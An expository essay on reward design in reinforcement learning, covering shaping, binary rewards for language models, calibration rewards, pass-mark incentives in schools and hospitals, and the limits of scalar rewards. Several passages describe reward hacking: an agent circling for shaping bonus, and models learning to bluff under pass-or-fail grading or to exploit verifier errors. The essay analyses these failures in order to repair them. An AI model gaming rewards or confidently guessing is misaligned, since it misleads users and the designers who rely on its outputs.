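Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that has to learn both at once will fall off many times before it reaches the goal by accident. In their first experiments, they therefore rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that led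 towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

Klassen reproduces the failure in a problem small enough to work out by hand. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. The direct route from the first position takes three moves and then the final one, for a total of 97. If each forward move between positions also earns a bonus of 3 points, the direct route earns 106, but a step forward and a step back together earn $2 - 1 = 1$ point instead of losing 2. Every such detour raises the total, so the agent scores highest by never reaching the goal.

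The repair is to charge for moving away as much as the designer pays for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

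$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent's objective shrinks rewards for each step it has to wait for them. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

Adding up the bonuses over a run shows why. Suppose the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$. Its bonuses, each discounted to the start, come to

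$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of $s_1$ enters the sum twice, as $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when the agent arrives there and as $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when it leaves, and the two cancel. The same happens to every state between the first and the last, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The agent can't change its starting state. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, every policy's total shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. (If the run never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to nothing.)

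In Klassen's row, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9. A step forward and a step back now lose 2 points in total, as they did before the shaping. The direct route still earns 106 points, and a route with one detour earns 104. Both totals are 9 points higher than without the bonus, so the detour is still a mistake.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form will, in some environments, make a worse policy come out best, so a designer who adds one needs to know more about her own environment to be sure it is harmless. The form is easy to break by accident, for instance by cutting runs off at a time limit and leaving the last potential in the total. Runs that stop close to the goal then keep part of their bonus, and an agent could prefer staying near the goal to a riskier attempt at reaching it.

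Ng and colleagues tried the method on a grid where the agent had to cross from one corner to the other and each attempted move worked 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, which is roughly the number of steps left. A potential like this estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from each state. A perfect estimate would make learning easy, but the designer would have to solve the problem first to supply it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning methods, a learner with the bonus makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates come from the potentials. The bonus therefore gives the learner better starting estimates without changing the objective.

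A potential-based bonus doesn't help GRPO tell failed attempts apart in the form described above, where each attempt receives a single total. All eight attempts start from the same problem, so the bonus adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. If all eight fail, they all still end up with zero. To separate a near miss from nonsense, the designer has to either credit individual steps or give some failed attempts more total reward than others. The second option loses the theorem's guarantee that the bonus won't change which policies are optimal.

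Suppose a program must pass ten tests, and the designer rewards it for the fraction it passes. One version always passes nine. Another passes all ten 80% of the time and otherwise crashes and passes none. The first earns 0.9 on average and the second 0.8, so training favours programs that never fully work. Under pass-or-fail scoring they would get 0 and 0.8. The designer can keep partial credit and still rank the second version higher by adding a large bonus for complete success, as Freire and Delgado did for planners with their fixed bonus $K$. If a tenth of the reward depends on the fraction passed and the rest on passing everything, the first version gets 0.09 on average and the second 0.80.

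### Learning from yes-or-no rewards

Some agents have learned difficult tasks without partial credit. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a robotic arm to push, slide, and pick up and place objects, using a reward that recorded only whether the task was complete. Their method works for agents that receive a goal, such as "move the puck to position X", as part of their input.

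Suppose the arm is trying to push the puck to X, but the puck stops at Y. The method stores the attempt twice, once as a failure to reach X and once as a success at reaching Y. *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes a version that stores several extra copies of each step, with substitute goals chosen at random from states the agent reached later in the same attempt. The agent learns to get the puck to many places it was never asked to reach, some of them close to X. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that training in these environments depended on this relabelling, and the policies they trained in simulation also worked on a physical robot.

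The reward always takes one of two values, which *Safety Guaranteed Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning Planner and Model Predictive Control* (2023) writes as −1 for every step on which the goal condition is false and 0 once it is true. The method gets its information by checking whether an attempt met other goals, so it needs a setting in which almost any outcome is a success at something worth learning. Puck positions have that property, but a failed proof is rarely a correct proof of some other useful theorem, so the method does not carry over easily to mathematics.

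Language models have nonetheless learned mathematics and programming from answers marked right or wrong. This training is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and its best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful applications of reinforcement learning to reasoning use a binary reward for correctness. In their experiments, such a reward raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 39.7% to 63.0% on questions that require combining several documents, and from 56.1% to 72.9% on mathematics.

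These models still got a training signal because they could already solve many of the problems. If a model solved every problem with probability 0.397, all eight attempts would pass or all eight would fail in fewer than 2% of its groups. Real problem sets mix easy and hard problems, which makes such groups more common, but a model that solves some problems at the start can improve on those, and that improvement may help it solve harder ones.

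Pass-or-fail reward is enough when the model succeeds reasonably often from the start, the verifier is accurate, and all successes are about equally good. If someone wants working code that is also short and readable, the third condition doesn't hold, and they usually have to score the answer against several written criteria. A verifier can also make errors that a model learns to exploit.

When the model rarely succeeds, much recent work keeps the pass-or-fail reward and changes something else. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several such methods. One resamples groups whose rewards are all the same, another predicts which problems will be uninformative and skips them, and a third builds a learning signal from the model's uncertainty about each word it writes. The paper considers it an open challenge to find a principled signal for groups with identical rewards that follows the progress of the reasoning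 and needs no outside computation.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the opening part of a correct solution and lets it finish. A controller adjusts the length of this opening to keep the success rate close to a target. The learning signal is largest when the success rate is one half, and for easy problems the controller can leave the opening out. The paper reports that this made a substantial fraction of the dead-zone problems learnable. The method achieves much of what partial credit is meant to achieve, because the model can practise the last third of a proof before it can produce the first two thirds, and it is never rewarded for an incomplete answer. However, the method requires a correct solution to every problem.

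### Why guessing always pays

Pass-or-fail marks can teach a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer, even if it succeeds often enough to learn. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. As with any yes-or-no goal, the expected score is the probability of success, so if the model's best answer is right with probability $p$, it earns $p$ points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove more generally that abstaining is never optimal under such marking, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answers.

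"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a language model, was asked for the researcher Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has a chance of about 1 in 365 of being right. That is too low to justify telling someone a birthday, but it is enough to justify guessing on a test scored only pass or fail, where a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank.

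Suppose a model trained with GRPO on pass-or-fail rewards attempts a question eight times, replying "I don't know" seven times and guessing once. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are zero and the model doesn't change. If the guess is right, training makes guessing more likely and "I don't know" less likely. Because only the lucky guesses change the model, it guesses more often after many such groups of attempts.

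Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations (confident, plausible statements that are false) to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They argue that pass-or-fail marking helps explain why later training doesn't remove hallucinations. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined used pass-or-fail marking and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. A finer scale therefore doesn't remove the incentive to guess if admitting ignorance scores near the bottom.

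They propose to penalise errors and to tell the model the penalty in advance. If the question asks the model to answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > t.$$

With a threshold of $t = 0.5$, a mistake loses 1 point, and with $t = 0.9$ it loses 9. Shifting and rescaling the marks gives an equivalent scheme in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" earns $t$. Both versions have three outcomes instead of two, so somebody has to decide how bad an error is compared with a missing answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm a mistake does in each use, which makes it impractical to set. They argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the question includes it.

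*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested credit for "I don't know" in training. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. Pass-or-fail scoring encourages a model to bluff on problems it can't yet solve, but too much credit for abstaining encourages it to give up. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem with a 1% success rate, and "I don't know" earns 0.3. The credit gives the model something to learn from even when no attempt succeeds, but in most cases it learns to stop trying, and then it won't find the solution later.

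### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold. They have the model give an answer together with a number $q$ between 0 and 1, its confidence that the answer is right. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The squared term is the Brier score, which statisticians have long used to assess weather forecasts. A correct answer at full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0.

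The combination might seem to invite a trick, since a model could give answers that are certainly wrong, state zero confidence and collect a perfect Brier score. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay. If the answer is right with probability $p$, then

$$E[R] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term lowers the reward unless the stated confidence equals the true probability. When the two are equal, the expected reward is $p^2$, which is higher for answers more likely to be right and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and an honest estimate of the probability that it is right.

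The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but Damani and colleagues point out that it fails here because its penalties have no limit. If the model's best answer has an even chance of being right, an honest report earns $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, on average. The model would do better to give an answer it knows to be wrong and say so, which earns 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B once with the pass-or-fail reward and once with their own. The training questions came from HotpotQA, where each question needs two paragraphs of evidence. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for a batch of answers and 60% of them are correct, the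 gap for that batch is 0.30.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other question sets | Calibration error, six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question the model was trained on. On mathematics, it lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9%. The pass-or-fail reward reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA, where the model gave more correct answers, but raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on question sets not used in training.

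Some of this improvement is possible without changing the reward. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether the pass-or-fail model's answers were right. It reached a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, but this method requires running two large models. Asking the pass-or-fail model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, lowering its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward still had a large error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of a correctness reward and a Brier score.

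With the confidence term, the model can still guess, but it has to label its guesses so the reader can decide how much confidence is enough.

### Pupils near the pass mark

A pass mark can also misdirect people who are trying to raise the number of passes. Imagine a teacher with 20 spare hours and three pupils who would score 25, 48 and 80 on a test with a pass mark of 50. Each hour of help raises a pupil's score by one point. Two hours would get the middle pupil a pass, but all 20 would leave the weakest at 45, still a fail, and the strongest will pass anyway. If only passes count, the teacher has no reason to help anyone but the middle pupil, even though an hour with any of the three would raise the average score equally.

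Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this pattern in Chicago's public schools. No Child Left Behind, a US federal law that took effect there in 2002, judged schools by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard, and the district had introduced a similar system of its own in 1996. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group's scores with the change in another's to cancel out influences common to both. After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range. The least academically advantaged pupils did not gain, and the evidence for the most advantaged was mixed.

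The weakest pupils may be the hardest to help under any system, which might also explain the result. But two further observations support the explanation based on the pass mark. First, the standard was stricter in some grades and years than in others, and Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of standard appears to determine how teachers divide their time between pupils of different abilities. Second, they cite fieldwork in Texas on how teachers changed their behaviour, and press reports from teachers. One teacher they quote said, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The school also told its teachers to cross off the children who were sure to pass.

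This happened because results were scored only pass or fail. Even if the test had measured every child's ability perfectly, raising a pupil's score from 25 to 45 would still not have counted as an improvement.

Pass-or-fail scoring directs effort to the cases that could go either way, which leaves out the crossed-off pupils just as it leaves out the problems that a model always fails or always solves. This can be an efficient order of work for a model, since hard problems can be postponed without harm until the model is ready for them, but a ten-year-old who has to wait loses a year of school.

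### The four-hour target

England set a similar threshold for its hospitals, with better results. From 2004, emergency departments had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the target to 95%. According to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the target was a key factor in judging a hospital's performance, and managers who missed it risked losing their jobs.

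Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, measured the effects of the four-hour target with what economists call a bunching design. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from one ten-minute interval to the next, including at four hours. With the target, departures spike just before four hours, and fewer patients than expected leave just after. The researchers estimated the smooth curve and compared it with the actual one to work out which patients the target affected and what happened to them.

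The target reduced those patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions. Doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, and an admission stops the clock whether or not the patient needs a bed. Yet the researchers found that mortality fell by 14%. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research organisation, uses a different measure and reports that the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, a relative fall of about 3%. Because so many patients were affected, this implies around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 for each year of healthy life gained, about what the health service ordinarily pays.

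The extra admissions could have saved those lives, which would mean the benefit came from the distortion itself. To check, Gruber and colleagues compared patients with conditions of different severity and hospitals with different levels of crowding. According to a column on the study at VoxEU, an economics site, mortality fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, but did not fall more where admissions had risen more. The column calls this comparison strongly suggestive but not causal. A Canadian study and two years of complete English records, both cited by Black (2022) in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, also link longer waits to more deaths.

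The threshold did less harm in emergency departments than in schools because it directed effort to people who were more likely to need it. A patient approaching four hours has already waited a long time and may be seriously ill, so hurrying her through often helps her, whereas the pupils just below the pass mark had no special need for the extra teaching.

The hospital study compares the target with no target, so it doesn't show that a yes-or-no limit works better than a graded measure, such as a charge for every minute of waiting. Under the four-hour rule, once a patient had been there for five hours, the hospital had already missed the target for her, and leaving her for another five hours would not have made its figures worse.

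## Can every goal be expressed as one number?

Every repair to pass-or-fail scoring so far has replaced a coarse number with a finer one, which assumes that some number can express what the designer wants. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), stated this assumption explicitly in his reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time.

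If he is right, an engineer can in principle build an agent for any goal by writing a suitable reward and training the agent to collect it. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which goals can be expressed as a reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, it always produces the preferred gamble.

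If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and utilities are easy to turn into rewards. The reward at each step is the change in the history's utility caused by the latest event, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating them requires a record of everything that has happened, because the same event may change the utility by different amounts after different pasts. Researchers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get one.

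### Five axioms and five people who break them

Let $t$ be a single event, let $A$ and $B$ be two ways things could continue, and let $t \cdot A$ mean $t$ followed by $A$. In terms of utilities, the fifth axiom requires a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 for which

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

An event can weaken the preference between two continuations or leave it as strong as before, but it cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that

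$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The utility of a history is then the reward for its first event plus the discounted utility of the rest. The discount can vary between events, and the preferences determine it.

For each axiom, there is an ordinary preference that breaks it:

- Completeness. A trustee has money for either a hospice or a concert hall, and she can't say that one is better or that they are equally good.
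- Transitivity. A tenant is looking at three flats, each a little larger than the last and £40 a month dearer. She prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because £40 hardly matters, but she prefers the first to the third, because £80 does.
- Independence. A parent with one sweet and two children doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. By this axiom, tossing a coin between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them.
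- Continuity. A taxi passenger wants the fastest ride, but not at the price of any increase, however small, in the chance of a fatal crash. No gamble between a fast ride and a crash is exactly as good to her as a slow ride.
- The fifth axiom. A diner wants fish on Tuesday if she had meat on Monday, and meat if she had fish.

The tenant would probably want to correct her preferences to avoid paying for pointless swaps. The parent and the diner are reasonable, and a fuller description of the outcomes can accommodate them. If the history records whether each child had a fair chance, the parent is no longer choosing between equally good outcomes. If the description of Tuesday's dinner includes Monday's, the diner is comparing different meals, so her preference doesn't reverse. The trustee and the passenger are harder to accommodate.

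### Options that have no ranking

The trustee's position differs from indifference. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 for the hospice would settle the matter. If she is still undecided with the extra £100, no pair of numbers can represent her view, because equal numbers would mean that the extra £100 decided the choice, and unequal numbers would mean that she already preferred one option.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass. They add that a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure either. Anyone who writes down a reward has to assume that such options are comparable. Abel and his colleagues urge researchers to stay open to other languages for describing goals.

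A defender of reward can correctly point out that the agent has to do something, so it will choose between the hospice and the concert hall whatever the trustee thinks. But choosing the hall because it had to pick something doesn't show that the hall is better. An agent that could represent the pair as unranked might hand the decision back to the trustee. An agent with only a single number for each option can't distinguish a pair she has never managed to compare from a pair she has ranked.

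### A requirement that comes before everything else

The passenger's preference is a requirement with absolute priority. Suppose the designer gives a fast arrival a reward of 1, a slow arrival 0 and a fatal crash −999,999. If the fast road has a chance $q$ of a crash and the slow road has none, the fast road has an expected reward of

$$(1 - q) \times 1 + q \times (-999{,}999) = 1 - 1{,}000{,}000\,q.$$

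The agent takes the fast road whenever the risk is below one in a million. A penalty a thousand times larger lowers the acceptable risk to about one in a billion, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

To represent the passenger's preferences, the designer needs an ordered list of numbers. The agent compares crash risks first and uses travelling time only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) develops this idea for agents that act over many steps. It builds on Hausner's result that dropping the continuity axiom leads to such lists, and it identifies a practical condition under which a reward needs two numbers to represent the preferences. The best policies under such a reward keep many of the convenient properties they have under a single-number reward.

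But absolute priority also has a drawback. Every taxi ride carries some risk, so a passenger who refused any increase in risk would stay at home. Nearly everything an agent does changes the chance of disaster at least slightly, so an agent with this priority would rarely use its second number. This is why the planner in Freire and Delgado's river example walked all the way to the bridge. Absolute priority makes more sense for a rule about the agent's own actions, such as "never switch off the brakes", because the agent can keep that rule with certainty and still have many options left.

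### Fish on Monday, meat on Tuesday

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from tasks instead of axioms. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and can convey it to him only by reward. They consider three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies. Alice is happy with any policy in the set and with no other.
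- An ordering of policies. Alice might count a few as excellent, some as good and some as bad, and leave the rest unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice might most want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, and otherwise to reach a halfway point within twenty.

For each kind, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions. Suppose Bob cooks for a canteen that opens on Mondays and Tuesdays. He can cook fish or meat, and Alice will accept any menu with a different dish each day. Let $m_F$ and $m_M$ be what Bob earns for cooking fish or meat on Monday, and $t_F$ and $t_M$ what he earns on Tuesday, after any discounting.

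| Monday | Tuesday | Bob's total | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Meat | $m_F + t_M$ | Yes |
| Meat | Fish | $m_M + t_F$ | Yes |
| Fish | Fish | $m_F + t_F$ | No |
| Meat | Meat | $m_M + t_M$ | No |

The totals of the two acceptable menus add up to $m_F + m_M + t_F + t_M$, and so do the totals of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable menus can't both have higher totals than both unacceptable ones. If Alice makes both acceptable menus optimal, the unacceptable ones become optimal too.

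She could settle for giving the highest reward to one acceptable menu, say fish on Monday and meat on Tuesday. Bob would then cook something acceptable in an ordinary week. But if the fishmonger fails to deliver one Monday, Bob will cook meat on both days, because his reward for Tuesday doesn't depend on what he cooked on Monday. The same problem arises if a robot on a grid may walk in any direction but must always walk in the same one.

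Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward could express each set. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express, and these failures became more common as the policies within a set became less alike. Random sets of policies probably don't resemble what people want, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often a designer would run into the problem.

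They also give Alice an efficient algorithm for checking. For any finite environment whose workings she knows, it either finds a reward that expresses her task or establishes that none exists. The answer may not carry over to other environments. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice needs to know where Bob will be working.

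### "Always" and "eventually"

Many goals, like the maintenance and achievement goals of planning, concern what happens over time. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A delivery robot's goal might be "always stay out of the road, and eventually reach the station".

The obvious way to turn "eventually reach the station" into a reward is to pay 1 on arrival and nothing otherwise. Most learning methods also discount rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arrival after $n$ steps is worth $0.99^n$. Suppose one route gets the robot there after 1 step with probability 0.9, and otherwise never, while another gets it there for certain after 20 steps. Their scores are

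$$0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{20} \approx 0.818.$$

The agent prefers the less reliable route, although "eventually" sets no time limit. The certain route scores lower whenever it takes more than 11 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent would choose correctly, because the certain route would score 0.980 and the less reliable one 0.899. But a certain route of 200 steps would score only 0.819, and the agent would again reject it. That may be what the person waiting at the station wants if she is in a hurry, but it is a mistake if she meant "eventually".

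*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no choice of reward removes the problem if the designer must fix the reward and a discount factor below 1 without knowing the transition probabilities. These are the chances that an action leads from one state to another. The paper describes a four-state environment where, for every such choice, some transition probabilities give a policy the highest expected reward but not the highest chance of reaching the goal. For any discount factor, the reliable route can be too slow to earn the most reward. The result holds even if the reward can depend on the whole history, and it applies to goals of always avoiding a state as well as eventually reaching one.

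For any particular world, a factor close enough to 1 does work, and Alur and colleagues review methods that rely on this. But how close it has to be depends on probabilities the designer doesn't know.

A designer can avoid discounting by using the average reward per step over an endless run. Suppose a simple device records whether the robot has reached the station and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The average is 1 if the robot ever arrives, however late, and 0 if it never does, so the expected average equals the probability of arriving. For "always stay out of the road", the device gives a reward of 1 at every step until the robot first enters the road, and 0 afterwards.

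Averages work less well for a goal such as "return to the charging dock again and again, for ever". A robot that docks once every thousand steps fully satisfies this goal, but a reward for each step at the dock gives it a thousandth of what a robot that never leaves would get. Alur and colleagues prove that no single device of this kind expresses the goal in every environment. They left open whether a designer could express it by building a different device for each set of states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a method for doing so that covers every goal in temporal logic. It also proves that a reward with no memory cannot generally express such goals, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. For example, a device that rewards a car for visiting a petrol station exactly once has to record whether the car has already been there.

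### Learning a goal that has no deadline

Goals without a deadline are also hard to learn. Suppose a robot must never fall and has to choose one of two ledges to stand on forever. The first never crumbles, and the second has a one-in-a-million chance of crumbling at each step. The robot survives with probability 1 on the first and probability 0 on the second, because over endless steps even a very unlikely event eventually happens. If the robot's estimates are off by one in a million, it may choose the second ledge. Alur and colleagues show that arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities can turn the best policy for an "always" goal into one that is certain to fail. Discounted rewards don't have this problem, because a fall in the distant future barely reduces the total.

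In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) determine which temporal-logic goals an agent can learn with a guarantee. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learned policy's chance of success is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The amount of experience needed may depend on $\delta$, $\epsilon$ and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. They prove that a goal is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether the agent has achieved it. An agent can therefore learn "reach the station within 100 steps" with this guarantee, but not "eventually reach the station".

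The core of their proof is a pair of environments that look identical until something rare happens. Imagine a robot in a room with two buttons. Each press of the right button opens the door with probability $p$, and each press of the wrong one locks the robot in for good with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which button is which, and until it has seen one of them work, it can only guess. To learn the right button with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it needs at least

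$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

presses, counting those from practice attempts after which it can start again. With $\delta = 0.1$, this is 1,609 presses if $p$ is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ could be smaller still, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. Yet everything depends on the choice, because pressing the right button for ever is certain to succeed and pressing the wrong one is certain to fail.

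A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has to get out within 100 steps and $p$ is one in a million, even the right button has only about a 0.01% chance of working in time, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the robot's chance of getting out.

The theorem covers every method that learns from samples, including methods that use no reward, so it is not an argument against using numbers in particular. The problem comes from a yes-or-no goal with no time limit. Yang and colleagues list several ways around it. The designer can set a deadline, accept a weaker guarantee, find out the smallest transition probability in advance, or give the goal a less demanding meaning. Discounting takes the last approach. It gives the distant future less weight, which makes the agent prefer the unreliable route to the station but also makes its objective learnable.

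### Measuring the margin

Control engineers often keep the logical formula but grade how well a system satisfies it. In signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that vary over time, each requirement gets a margin. If a robot has to stay more than 2 metres from the road, its margin at any moment is its distance from the road minus 2. The score for "always" is the lowest margin over the run, and the score for "eventually" is the highest. If the robot must always keep its distance, a run with distances of 5, 3 and 2.4 metres has margins of 3, 1 and 0.4, so it scores 0.4. When two requirements both have to hold, the lower of their scores counts. A positive score means the robot satisfied the formula, and a negative one means it didn't. Alur and colleagues mention a method that turns such formulas into rewards for runs of a fixed length.

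With margins, a learner can tell a near miss from a bad failure. But an agent that maximises its expected margin may not maximise its chance of satisfying the formula. Suppose one path always gives the robot a margin of 0.4, while another gives a margin of 3 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The second path has an expected margin of 2.6, so the agent takes it and violates the formula one time in ten. If a formula combines a distance with a delay, someone must also decide how many metres are equivalent to a second.

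### More memory or more numbers

The usual reply to the canteen example is to put more into the state. If Tuesday's state includes Monday's dinner, Alice can give Bob a reward of 1 for cooking something different. In principle this always works for a goal that breaks only the fifth axiom, because the state can include the whole history, but the number of states soon becomes enormous. With ten dishes and a rule about the last five dinners, there are 100,000 possible sequences to distinguish.

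A reward machine keeps the memory small. It has a few internal states, a rule for moving between them after each event, and a reward that depends on the current state. The device that recorded whether the robot had reached the station was a reward machine with two states, and the canteen example also needs very little memory. If the agent can observe both the machine's state and the environment's, the reward becomes Markov again, and standard learning methods apply.

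Memory doesn't help with limits on averages. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible on no more than 10 litres of fuel a day on average. Plan A earns £50 a day and burns 10 litres, and plan B earns £80 and burns 12. The firm prefers A, because B is over the limit. If the taxi instead spends half of all days in the garage, earning and burning nothing, plan A averages £25 and 5 litres, and plan B averages £40 and 6 litres. Both are now within the limit, so the firm prefers B. Mixing each plan with the same third option has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constraints can break both independence and continuity.

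A designer can express the firm's goal with two rewards, one for earnings and one for fuel, and a rule for using them together, but no general-purpose method is best. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective for policies that choose actions from the current state alone. Reward machines, temporal logic and average reward can each express tasks that the other two can't. The most expressive methods can represent everything the others can, but the researchers suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general.

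### Is one number enough for intelligence?

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. In response, Vamplew and colleagues argued in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a single number is insufficient and that agents should have several explicit rewards.

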